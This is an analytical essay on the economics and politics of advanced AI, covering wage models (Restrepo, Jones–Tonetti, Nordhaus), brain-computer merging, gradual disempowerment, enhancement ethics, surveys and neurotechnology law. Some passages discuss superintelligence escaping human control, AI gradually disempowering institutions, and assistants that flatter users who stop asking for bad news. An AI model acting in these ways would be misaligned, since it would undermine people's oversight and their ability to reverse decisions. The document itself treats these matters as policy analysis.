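Long-run wages therefore depend on whether workers always have a harder job to move to. A brain has finite capacity, so a machine with the right software should be able to do any job at some finite cost. This suggests that harder jobs eventually run out, though the same limit doesn't apply to people's preference for human company.

### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

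Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, asks in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) what happens in the long run once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do any valuable work with enough computing power. He does not assume that firms will automate everything, because some jobs may need so much computing power that it is better used elsewhere.

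He divides work into essential, or "bottleneck", work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Examples include producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping order. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and customer support. He says academic economics may also be supplementary.

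Computers eventually take part in all essential work. One might expect people and computers to specialize instead, as two countries do when they trade. But the number of people is nearly fixed while computing keeps growing, so if people alone did some essential task, that task would soon hold back everything else. Where all work is essential and all workers are alike, output becomes

Y = A(Q + cH)

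where Q is the total amount of computing, H is the number of workers, c is the computing it would take to replace one of them, and A is the output from a unit of computing. A worker adds Ac to output, and that is the wage. No employer will pay more, because the same money would buy computing that does the job. People in supplementary jobs that computers have not taken over earn less than this, since otherwise it would pay to automate those jobs as well.

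The labour share cannot exceed the workers' part of the total, cH/(Q + cH), which shrinks towards zero as Q grows. If replacing a worker takes as much computing as a brain performs, and everyone works, then labour receives at most half of all income at Kurzweil's crossover. Suppose income at that date is 100, split equally between workers and the owners of computers. After computing has doubled ten more times, the owners receive 51,200. The workers still receive 50, but the labour share has fallen to 0.1 per cent.

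Restrepo argues that total wages do not fall below their pre-AGI level. A representative group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, moving them to the zone would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy already uses everyone efficiently. Some workers can still lose a great deal, because the argument applies only to total wages.

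It also requires that only labour and computing are scarce. A zone without AGI would have to compete with the owners of data centres for land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges this but replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of both, and that the combined income from wages and land would still rise. A worker who owns no land might not gain, however. The assumption about scarcity explains most of his disagreement with Hanson, in whose model other capital becomes scarce relative to machine workers.

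The transition to this outcome could be gradual or abrupt. If chips are scarce, computers take over each job gradually and wages adjust continuously. If chips are plentiful and software limits automation, a working new program can take over a job immediately. People whose last remaining task it automates see their pay drop at once to the cost of computing, while those whose work software still can't do may earn large premiums.

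Restrepo claims that much of today's work "may never be automated". Fortune (2026) reported a stronger version, that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. That is less reassuring than it sounds, since a job can escape automation because it pays too little.

### What the ceiling might be in dollars

Suppose that replacing a worker takes 10^15 operations per second, Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, and that software can use them as well as a brain does. At late-2025 prices, chips with that capacity cost about $6,000. Suppose also that servers, buildings and electricity double the cost, and that the equipment lasts four years. Running it continuously then costs $3,000 a year, or about 34 cents an hour. At that rate, the 1,800 hours a full-time employee might work in a year cost about $620. The table repeats the calculation for higher estimates, up to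 the 10^18 that Restrepo cites as the top of the range for a brain.

| Operations per second to replace a worker | Cost per hour | Cost of a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | $0.34 | $620 |
| 10^16 | $3.40 | $6,200 |
| 10^17 | $34 | $62,000 |
| 10^18 | $340 | $620,000 |

A worker paid $50,000 a year would be far too expensive in the first two rows and still worth employing in the last two. But if computing per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, even the figure in the last row will fall below $50,000 in a little over six years.

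These are costs of production, while Restrepo's ceiling is what computing could earn in its best other use. The two can differ for years. If a machine that costs $620 a year could do work worth $50,000, firms would want far more of them than manufacturers could supply, and its owner could charge nearly $50,000. Rents for AI chips rose in 2026 even as new chips became cheaper per operation, which shows that such a gap can open. Competition between chipmakers would eventually close it, unless memory, electricity or something else stayed scarce.

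### How much a few human tasks can hold back

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models AI as a further stage of automation. In the model, growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both production and research, but bottlenecks might prevent this. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how strong the bottlenecks are.

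Their central number is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is a "weak link": even an infinite amount of one cannot replace the others. Suppose machines suddenly did a group of tasks without limit, and that those tasks accounted for a share s of the economy's spending. Output would be multiplied by

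(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume that all the work someone could do on a computer has a share of one third. Unlimited amounts of that work would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, and by half if it is 0.5. Output would more than triple if σ is 0.75, and the gain is infinite if it is 1. The modest results depend heavily on their choice of 0.3.

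This calculation holds the list of automated tasks fixed. In the full model, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation, and growth speeds up at a rate that depends on how fast machines improve. If machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down by then, but it shows how fast the feedback could become.

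Both versions rest on a history of automation that Jones and Tonetti compiled by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period. They call this measurement "heroic" and their numbers preliminary.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to these weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) accepts much of the reasoning but expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because its author thinks automation will come sooner. Research could be the hardest bottleneck to remove. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix very quickly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

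In the long run, the split of income between capital and labour depends on whether some tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti find that capital's share rises to 100 per cent, as in Restrepo's model, if machines can eventually do everything, but falls to zero if 3 per cent of tasks always need people. In the second case, machine output becomes so plentiful that it costs almost nothing, and people spend nearly all their money on the few things that machines can't provide. Restrepo rules out this outcome by assuming that enough computing can replace any worker, including a therapist.

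### Wages that soar while the labour share vanishes

The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus modelled a case between these extremes in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He treats the whole economy as a combination of labour and information capital, and asks how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, better computers eventually stop adding to growth. If it is above 1, information capital comes to dominate production and growth accelerates without limit, because output pays for more information capital, which produces more output. Restrepo's model lacks this feedback loop because he takes the growth of computing as given, so output grows steadily even when computers do the research.

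In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers is constant and information capital improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth seems to change little for decades, then accelerates sharply after about 70 years. Capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent, yet by year 80 wages are growing by 200 per cent a year. Wages rise because machines are imperfect substitutes for people, so adding machines still makes each worker somewhat more productive. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* makes the same point with a different formula, in which wages are high even though machines could produce everything without people.

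| Model | Assumption | Wages in the long run | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Machines can do every job, but other capital is scarce | Fall with computer prices | Towards 0 |
| Restrepo | Machines can do every job, and only labour and computing are scarce | Level off | Towards 0 |
| Nordhaus | Machines replace people easily but not perfectly | Rise ever faster | Towards 0 |
| Jones and Tonetti | 3% of tasks always need people | Rise slowly | Towards 100% |

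A falling labour share means that workers are becoming worse off relative to the owners of machines, but it doesn't prove that they are getting poorer.

### Tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus counts growth of 20 per cent a year as a singularity, and he proposed six tests of whether the American economy was approaching one. Using data up to about 2015, he concluded that it was not near. Three tests were negative: productivity growth was not accelerating, capital was not growing faster than output, and he found no sign that official statistics were understating rapid growth. A fourth was inconclusive because the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was too close to 1. The other two were weakly positive, because capital's share of income and information technology's share of all capital were both rising. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's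 share of income reaches 80 per cent, which would happen around 2100 if the share kept rising at its rate since 2000.

The 2100 date deserves less weight than the negative results because it comes from extending a straight line, while the theory being tested predicts that the trend will steepen.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps a version of these tests up to date. It retains three of Nordhaus's six tests and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. It drops the ratio of capital to output because an economy that ran on machines might well get more output from each unit of capital, which would lower the ratio. So one of Nordhaus's three negative results may not count against a singularity.

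In July 2026, two of the lab's twelve indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence". It rates a result as mild if it is above the 80th percentile of what its researchers would expect had the measure stayed around its 2010 level, and strong if it reaches the 95th. If the twelve indicators were independent, two or three would reach at least the mild threshold by chance. Six did, but several of them overlap. The two strong results, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, continue trends that began long before modern AI.

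Growth in output and productivity, the measures that matter most, showed no break. The measure closest to the core mechanism also showed none. The lab estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics ends up with the owners of capital, counting their share at every supplier. This figure would reach 100 per cent if machines could build more machines without people, but it has been flat or slightly falling.

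### Adoption and jobs so far

Even the number of people who use AI at work is uncertain. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* reports that two surveys show the share of workers using generative AI rising towards half, while a third shows a decline. American firms lead in adoption but expect to use little more AI than they do now, whereas firms in Britain, Germany and Australia expect their use to grow.

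The most discussed evidence that AI is replacing workers concerns the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied the records of a large American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline, perhaps because AI is better at a beginner's textbook knowledge than at what people learn on the job. But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and software companies, which employ many of these beginners, had hired heavily during the pandemic. The study adjusts for shocks that hit a whole firm, but this would not account for a firm that cut only its junior programming jobs for such reasons. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and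 found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours.

Neither result favours any of the long-run models, because all of them allow a slow start. In Hanson's model, wages rise until machines become cheap enough to replace people, and in Nordhaus's simulation the first decades look ordinary. In the slower version of Jones and Tonetti's model, capital's share can eventually go to 100 per cent, go to zero or stay where it is, but all three scenarios follow almost the same path for 75 years. A decline in junior hiring fits Restrepo's rough transition, but it also fits a temporary adjustment after which young people move into other work.

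Better evidence would come from a job that machines can already do completely. If pay in that job fell with the price of computing and the people who left it found no comparable work, Hanson's mechanism would be operating. If they instead moved to better-paid tasks that machines had made more valuable, the weak links would still be protecting them.

### Who would be paid for a merged worker's output

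Kurzweil argues that machines won't replace people because people will merge with them. Whether merging would protect people's income depends on who owns the machine part and whether that part can work without the person.

Suppose a person can produce $50,000 worth of work a year, and the machine part could produce $100,000 by itself. If the two together produce $150,000, the machine's owner won't rent it out for less than the $100,000 it could earn alone, so the person still earns $50,000. If they produce $170,000, the person and the owner have an extra $20,000 to divide, but a person who would need brain surgery to change suppliers is in a poor position to bargain for it. And if the person overrules the machine when it is right, the pair might produce only $90,000, less than the machine could alone. The experiments with doctors suggest this is a real possibility.

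People who own their machine part receive the whole $150,000, but $100,000 of it is a return on capital. They would get the same return from owning an identical machine in a data centre, without surgery, so the entire gain in this example comes from ownership rather than merging.

Merging raises a worker's income when the machine part is useless without a person. The speech implant that helped T15 keep his job, for example, cannot do the job for him. If several companies sold such devices, competition would hold the price near cost and users would keep most of the benefit, at least until so many other workers had one that pay for their work fell. Merging protects workers this way only during Hanson's first phase, in which machines complement people.

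An upload would be in a harder position because anyone with its file could run more copies to compete with the original. Hanson points out that whoever pays to create a machine mind must recover the money from its earnings, either by owning it or by lending to it. Owning a mind that remembers being a person would be slavery, and lending to it would leave it with a fixed debt while its wages halved every two years.

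### Abundance, basic income and ownership

Kurzweil expects the benefits to reach everyone. According to the Cato Institute review of his 2024 book, he cites a McKinsey estimate that existing technology could automate tasks that take up 63 per cent of working time in developed economies. He thinks half of that change could happen by 2030 if firms adopt AI quickly, while McKinsey expected it around 2045. He predicts new kinds of work and enough material abundance to support people who can't retrain, including through a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. He concedes that a payment does not replace the sense of purpose a job gives.

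In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that superhuman intelligences would seem like "transcendent servants" to biological people, and that serving them would take only a trivial portion of the machines' capacity. This is arithmetically possible if growth is fast enough. Paying every person half of today's average income would now take half of all output. In Hanson's example, the same payment would take less than 1 per cent after ten years of rapid growth. But if income per person grows by 2 per cent a year, it would still take about 41 per cent after a decade. Growth makes a basic income easily affordable only in the explosive-growth models, and machines could displace workers well before such growth occurs.

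None of the models guarantees that anyone will make the payment. Servants usually work for whoever owns or pays them, and a person with no wage and no property could not own or pay them. In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) assume that only capitalists and skilled workers save, and find that automation increases both growth and inequality. Nordhaus notes that people own most capital through corporations, so its income would still go to people. Which people receive it would depend on taxes, inheritance and politics.

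Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2017 that the gains from AI could in principle leave everybody better off, because the winners gain more than the losers lose. Whether everybody does benefit depends on how cheaply a government can redistribute those gains. Korinek and Stiglitz favoured taxing windfalls, such as higher returns on land, because these taxes do little to discourage production. They also suggested shorter patents, which would pass the benefit of an invention to consumers sooner.

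Restrepo considers two remedies: a universal income paid out of the gains, and treating computing as a public resource, like land, whose returns go to everyone. The two can pay out the same amount, but a legislature sets a basic income and can cut it, whereas a share in the machines grows with their earnings without a new vote each year. However, people who were free to sell their shares might do so early, while wages were still high and the shares still cheap.

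## Who would hold power: arguments, surveys and laws

A share in the machines has value only while courts and governments uphold it. If machines also took over most of the work of governing, people would need another way to make sure those institutions still served them. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both proposed merging with machines as the answer.

### Merging as protection

Musk has given several arguments for merging. In 2017 he tweeted that Neuralink aspired to "avoid AI becoming other" (Shen, 2017), meaning something separate from people that might turn on them. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he called the aim a "democratization of intelligence" that would stop governments and large corporations from monopolizing it. In remarks collected on the website organism.earth, he says that if billions of people merged, the outcome for humanity would be "the sum of human will". According to ITPro's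 *Elon Musk*, he also told a conference in Dubai that a fast interface "maybe solves the control problem", which is how to ensure that machines cleverer than people still do what people want.

Musk models this kind of control on the brain. He says the cortex works mostly to satisfy the limbic system, older structures involved in emotion and drives, and that AI could become a third layer on top. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither survives without the other. An AI model in a data centre would keep running after its user died, and would probably be serving millions of other people at the same time.

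In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he thought, humans might be only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer's main one. He wanted "one team" whose members all care about one another. But humans already belong to one species and still fight wars, so merging would not guarantee such a team. Altman also counted close friendship with a chatbot as a possible form of merger, though the chatbot would remain as separate as before.

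The democratic argument depends on who controls the machine part. If a billion people connect their brains to a model that one company owns, the company keeps its monopoly and also gains access to their brains. EA Forum's *Brain-computer interfaces* notes an argument that such devices could make lasting totalitarianism significantly more likely. Implants like T15's can already detect silent counting, which suggests how a government might one day look for disloyal thoughts.

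*Humanity's Next Leap* reaches the same conclusion as Altman for a different reason. Its author expects AI development to continue because limiting it would take unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and doubts that people can keep their grasp on the world without a closer fusion with machines. The argument gives a reason to want a merger to work but no evidence that it would.

### Bostrom's objections

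Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain-computer interfaces are an unlikely route to superhuman intelligence. *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarizes his reasons. Implants carry serious medical risks, and Bostrom cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. Healthy people would accept implants only for a very large benefit, and a screen already provides most of the possible benefits. By his figure, the eye sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex interprets them very well.

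Better surgery could reduce the medical risks, but his last objection would remain. Sending more data into the brain does little good unless the brain can also process it faster, which would mean upgrading almost the whole brain. A device that could do this would amount to a human-level AI, and it would not need to be implanted.

That is a serious problem for the idea that merging with machines would protect people, because it suggests that the machine they need protection from will arrive first. Inverse's *Elon Musk Says Neuralink Could Bring A.I. Superintelligence to the Brain* reports Musk as saying that Neuralink must succeed before digital superintelligence arrives, or soon after, to minimize the risk to humanity. On current trends, engineers are about a century away from recording every neuron in a human brain. A superintelligent machine might design the implant much sooner, but people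 would then have to trust that machine before the implant could protect them from it.

Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* replies to Bostrom that nanobots might later this century connect human brains to enormous computing power, while the brains set the values and goals. But such hybrids might still have to compete with machines not connected to a brain.

### The cost of waiting for a person

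*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) presents a simple model of this competition. An implant adds a limited amount to a person's ability, while AI grows exponentially, so from some date onward

AI's ability > human ability + the implant's contribution

The paper proposes adding brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, once implants reach their limit. But exponential growth eventually overtakes any fixed addition, so the organoid would have to keep growing. In the model, a larger organoid poses a greater risk to the person's identity.

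Kurzweil's hybrid avoids that result because its machine part grows as fast as any other machine. Its disadvantage is delay. Suppose a person must still do a fraction h of the work on a project, measured by how long the work would take without machines, and the machine part does the rest k times faster. The project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If a person would need 100 hours for a project, but does only 5 hours of the work and leaves the rest to a machine that is a thousand times faster, the project takes about 5 hours and 6 minutes. The machine alone would need 6 minutes. Doubling the machine's speed saves the hybrid less than 3 minutes, because the person's part takes nearly all the time. To keep up with the machine alone, the hybrid would have to reduce the person's part to almost nothing.

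The pressure may start well before machines can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will first have to compete with human-AI teams. If the teams that hand over the most judgement to the AI are also the most efficient, they could displace people who work without AI, and important work could drift from human values even while a person nominally does it.

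The first of two good replies to the competition argument is that people can choose to keep the slower system in charge. Courts take months over cases that a clerk could settle in an afternoon, and people in democracies accept the delay of elections because they care who decides as well as how fast. A rule that only people may authorize a military strike would put no country at a disadvantage if every country obeyed it. But a country would gain by cheating, so the rule would need inspections and penalties. A government can much more easily enforce this kind of rule on companies within its own country.

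The other reply is that enhanced people might be better at overseeing AI. They would only need to notice when something had gone wrong, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In the discussion below *SRG 4*, one reader suggested that people with greatly enhanced intelligence might solve the problem of dangerous AI, if humanity survived until those people grew up. Another answered that smarter people can also have more dangerous ideas. An overseer also has to know when to overrule the machine, and the experiments with doctors suggest that this is difficult and gets harder as the machine's mistakes become rarer.

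### How institutions could stop serving people

People could also lose power without any machine trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they would suffer if people were neglected too badly. AI could weaken both kinds of influence, but the second is easier to overlook because every society so far has had it.

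The argument begins with the economy, where consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output and about 60 per cent of output has gone to workers for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI does the work, the wages disappear and companies have less reason to produce for ordinary consumers. Firms that insist on human oversight also lose business to firms that do not, so managers may hand over to AI decisions they would rather keep.

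The state changes next, because it relies on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Historically, this dependence gave governments a reason to educate people and grant them political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. A state that taxed AI companies could be in a similar position. If machines also staffed its police and army, it would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

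Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep a harmful idea going without human believers. They could also produce and test new versions of it faster than people learn to resist them.

Kulveit and colleagues think that using a healthy system to correct the others can move the problem from one to another. If a government replaces lost wages with a basic income, people can keep buying things, but they depend on the state for their living, and the state depends less on them. Companies can also spend their profits from automation on lobbying and advertising, which makes further automation easier.

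In the milder outcome, called relative disempowerment, people would live comfortably but no longer decide much. In the more severe one, called absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs because AI companies would outbid them for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of regaining their influence. A society that has automated most jobs but can still vote to reverse the change is therefore not permanently disempowered.

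Merging would slow this process and protect merged people's wages only if the economy and the state still needed their human part.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many decisions people still make, taxing income from AI, limiting what AI systems may own, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopted them could fall behind those that did not. They also say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

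### Whether everyone would lose

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, objects that the economic argument proves less than its proponents claim. If wages disappear, all income goes to the people who own capital. They could have AI invest for them, and competition would not force them to give the AI any property of its own. A few people would therefore probably become extremely powerful. They could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough of them to negotiate a way out. The author guesses that a future in which all humans lose power, even though AI does what its users want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

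This is a strong objection to the claim about all of humanity, but it is little reassurance for anyone without capital. It also assumes that ownership will continue to bring control. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The notes also describe another way the owners might lose out. People might come to believe that AI systems deserve resources of their own, choose assistants that flatter them and stop asking for bad news, while those who insisted on honest AI became a shrinking minority.

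The notes also reject the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might serve their interests better than they do. That could be true of a single decision, but people who gave up the ability to take decisions back would have no remedy if the AI turned out to be less well aligned than they thought.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes these scenarios on different grounds, arguing that they contain only feedback that makes things worse and show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Real people, he argues, interpret what is happening to them and organize against it. He also suggests that the expectation of superhuman AI could set off a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before any such machine exists. He compares this to a bank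 run, in which the belief that a bank will fail is enough to make it fail.

Jedlička is right that a forecast without strikes, protests or new political parties is incomplete. But opposition can fail, and its chances depend on timing. Workers have the most leverage while employers still need them, and protesters have the most while soldiers can still refuse orders. A movement that formed only after AI had replaced workers and soldiers would be much weaker.

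Kurzweil expects unenhanced people to do well even without such leverage, because the "transcendent servants" of his 2001 essay would look after them as a "revered biological legacy". He relies on reverence for people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues look for dependence on people. But in the same essay, Kurzweil says technological progress will "literally get out of our control", and in 2006 he wrote that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled". If nobody can control the servants, they will look after people only as long as they want to. The low cost of this care wouldn't guarantee it either. Humanity could protect every wild chimpanzee for a tiny fraction of its income, yet chimpanzees continue to lose their forests.

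### Enhanced and unenhanced people

If merging did work, it might divide people into those who had merged and those who had not. Philosophers have debated this kind of division for decades, though they have mostly considered enhancement by genes and drugs.

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a shared human nature, and that people who changed that nature in themselves might claim superior rights. Nicholas Agar, in *Humanity's End* (2010), accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond current human abilities. He thinks it would cut them off from many of the experiences and relationships they value as humans. He has also argued that radically enhanced beings might acquire a higher moral status, and so feel entitled to sacrifice ordinary people for their own benefit, much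 as people now use animals in experiments.

Allen Buchanan, in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), replies that full moral status has a threshold. Anyone who can understand reasons and answer for their actions has the same basic rights, and a Nobel laureate has no greater right to life than anybody else. This is a good account of the rights unenhanced people would have, but it doesn't guarantee that enhanced people would respect those rights.

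Buchanan himself raises a more practical worry, that people without enhancements might be unable to take part in an economy built around people who have them. Someone who can't read has the same rights as everyone else but finds it hard to hold a job, open a bank account or understand a contract. An unenhanced person in an economy designed for merged workers could be in much the same position. This exclusion would worsen the problem described in the argument about the state, because a government that depended on an enhanced minority for its revenue would have most reason to listen to that minority.

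Whether enhancement widens the gap depends on its price and on what it does. Buchanan points out that mobile phones began as luxuries for the rich and spread to poor countries within a few decades, and that reading is more useful when other people can read too. An implant that helped scientists cure diseases could benefit people who never had one. But if it mainly helped its owner beat other candidates for the same job, everyone would feel pressure to get one, and once everyone had, they would all have undergone surgery without getting ahead.

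Michael Sandel's objection to enhancement in *The Case against Perfection* (2007) would remain even if everyone had equal access to it. He thinks people share with the less fortunate partly because they see their own talents as undeserved gifts. If people could buy talents, the successful might decide that the unsuccessful should have bought better ones. Sandel is mainly concerned with parents who choose their children's genes, but his point would apply even more directly to an adult who chose an implant. However, this is a prediction about attitudes, and gratitude for luck is already far from universal, since some rich people credit their success to hard work.

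Julian Savulescu defends enhancement as a way to improve lives, and argues that a fair society could offer it first to those who start with the least. But in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), he and Ingmar Persson warned that technology has made it far easier to cause enormous harm than to prevent it, and that moral motivation has not kept up. They therefore wanted research into moral as well as cognitive enhancement. A merged person with a thousand times today's abilities but no stronger moral motivation could be as dangerous as the machine the merger was supposed to control.

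### What people say they want

In 2016, the Pew Research Center surveyed 4,726 American adults about a brain chip that would make healthy people much better at concentrating and processing information. About 32 per cent said they would want one and 66 per cent said they would not. The survey also found that 73 per cent expected inequality to increase, because at first only the wealthy would be able to get the chips.

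Pew asked again in November 2021, surveying 10,260 adults about chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Twenty per cent wanted one for themselves and 78 per cent did not. Thirteen per cent thought widespread use would be a good idea for society, 56 per cent thought it would be a bad idea and the rest were unsure. Six in ten thought most people would feel pressure to get an implant if implants became common. The wording changed between the surveys, so the fall from 32 to 20 per cent may not reflect a change of opinion.

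People were much more favourable towards medical uses. In the 2021 survey, 77 per cent supported implants that would help paralyzed people move. Some of the opposition to enhancement seems to depend on the chips' design, since 59 per cent said the chips would be more acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off, and 53 per cent said the same if the chips needed no surgery.

Both surveys came before ChatGPT and Neuralink's first human implant, so opinion may have changed. Respondents were also judging a product that nobody could see or try, and people often reject an unfamiliar technology in a survey but buy it later. Even 20 per cent of American adults is more than 50 million people, enough to put competitive pressure on the rest if the chips worked as described.

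### What the law covers

The new laws on neurotechnology mainly protect data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data that one of its headsets had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment.

Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Both laws cover measurements of the brain and of nerves elsewhere in the body. Colorado requires companies to get consent before they process the data, but its law applies only when someone uses the data, or intends to use it, to identify a person. California's law applies without that condition, but it generally lets consumers limit how a company uses the data rather than requiring consent beforehand. California also excludes anything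 inferred from other kinds of information, so a company's guess about someone's mood based on their typing doesn't count as neural data.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers uses outside medicine, advises against non-medical use by children and warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity. It has the widest scope of these measures but is not legally binding. In September 2025, three US senators introduced the MIND Act, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how to protect neural data. The bill would not determine whether healthy people may have implants.

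None of these measures sets rules for who may enhance a healthy brain, or how far. Older laws on medical devices come closer. American law counts a product as a device if its maker intends it to affect the structure or any function of the body, so a company selling a memory implant to healthy people would have to show the FDA that it was safe and effective. European rules also cover equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull for non-medical purposes. But once the FDA has approved an implant for patients, American doctors may generally use it for other purposes, though the company may not advertise those uses. Enhancement could therefore begin with a doctor's decision about one person, without any legislature voting on it.

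Device law covers whether a product is safe and does what its maker claims. It doesn't cover who owns the model the implant connects to, whether the user can switch to another supplier, who will maintain the implant if the company fails, or whether employers can pressure people to get one. Since 2006, Wisconsin has prohibited anyone from requiring a person to have a microchip implanted. That would probably stop a company from ordering its staff to accept a brain chip, but not from promoting the people who had one.
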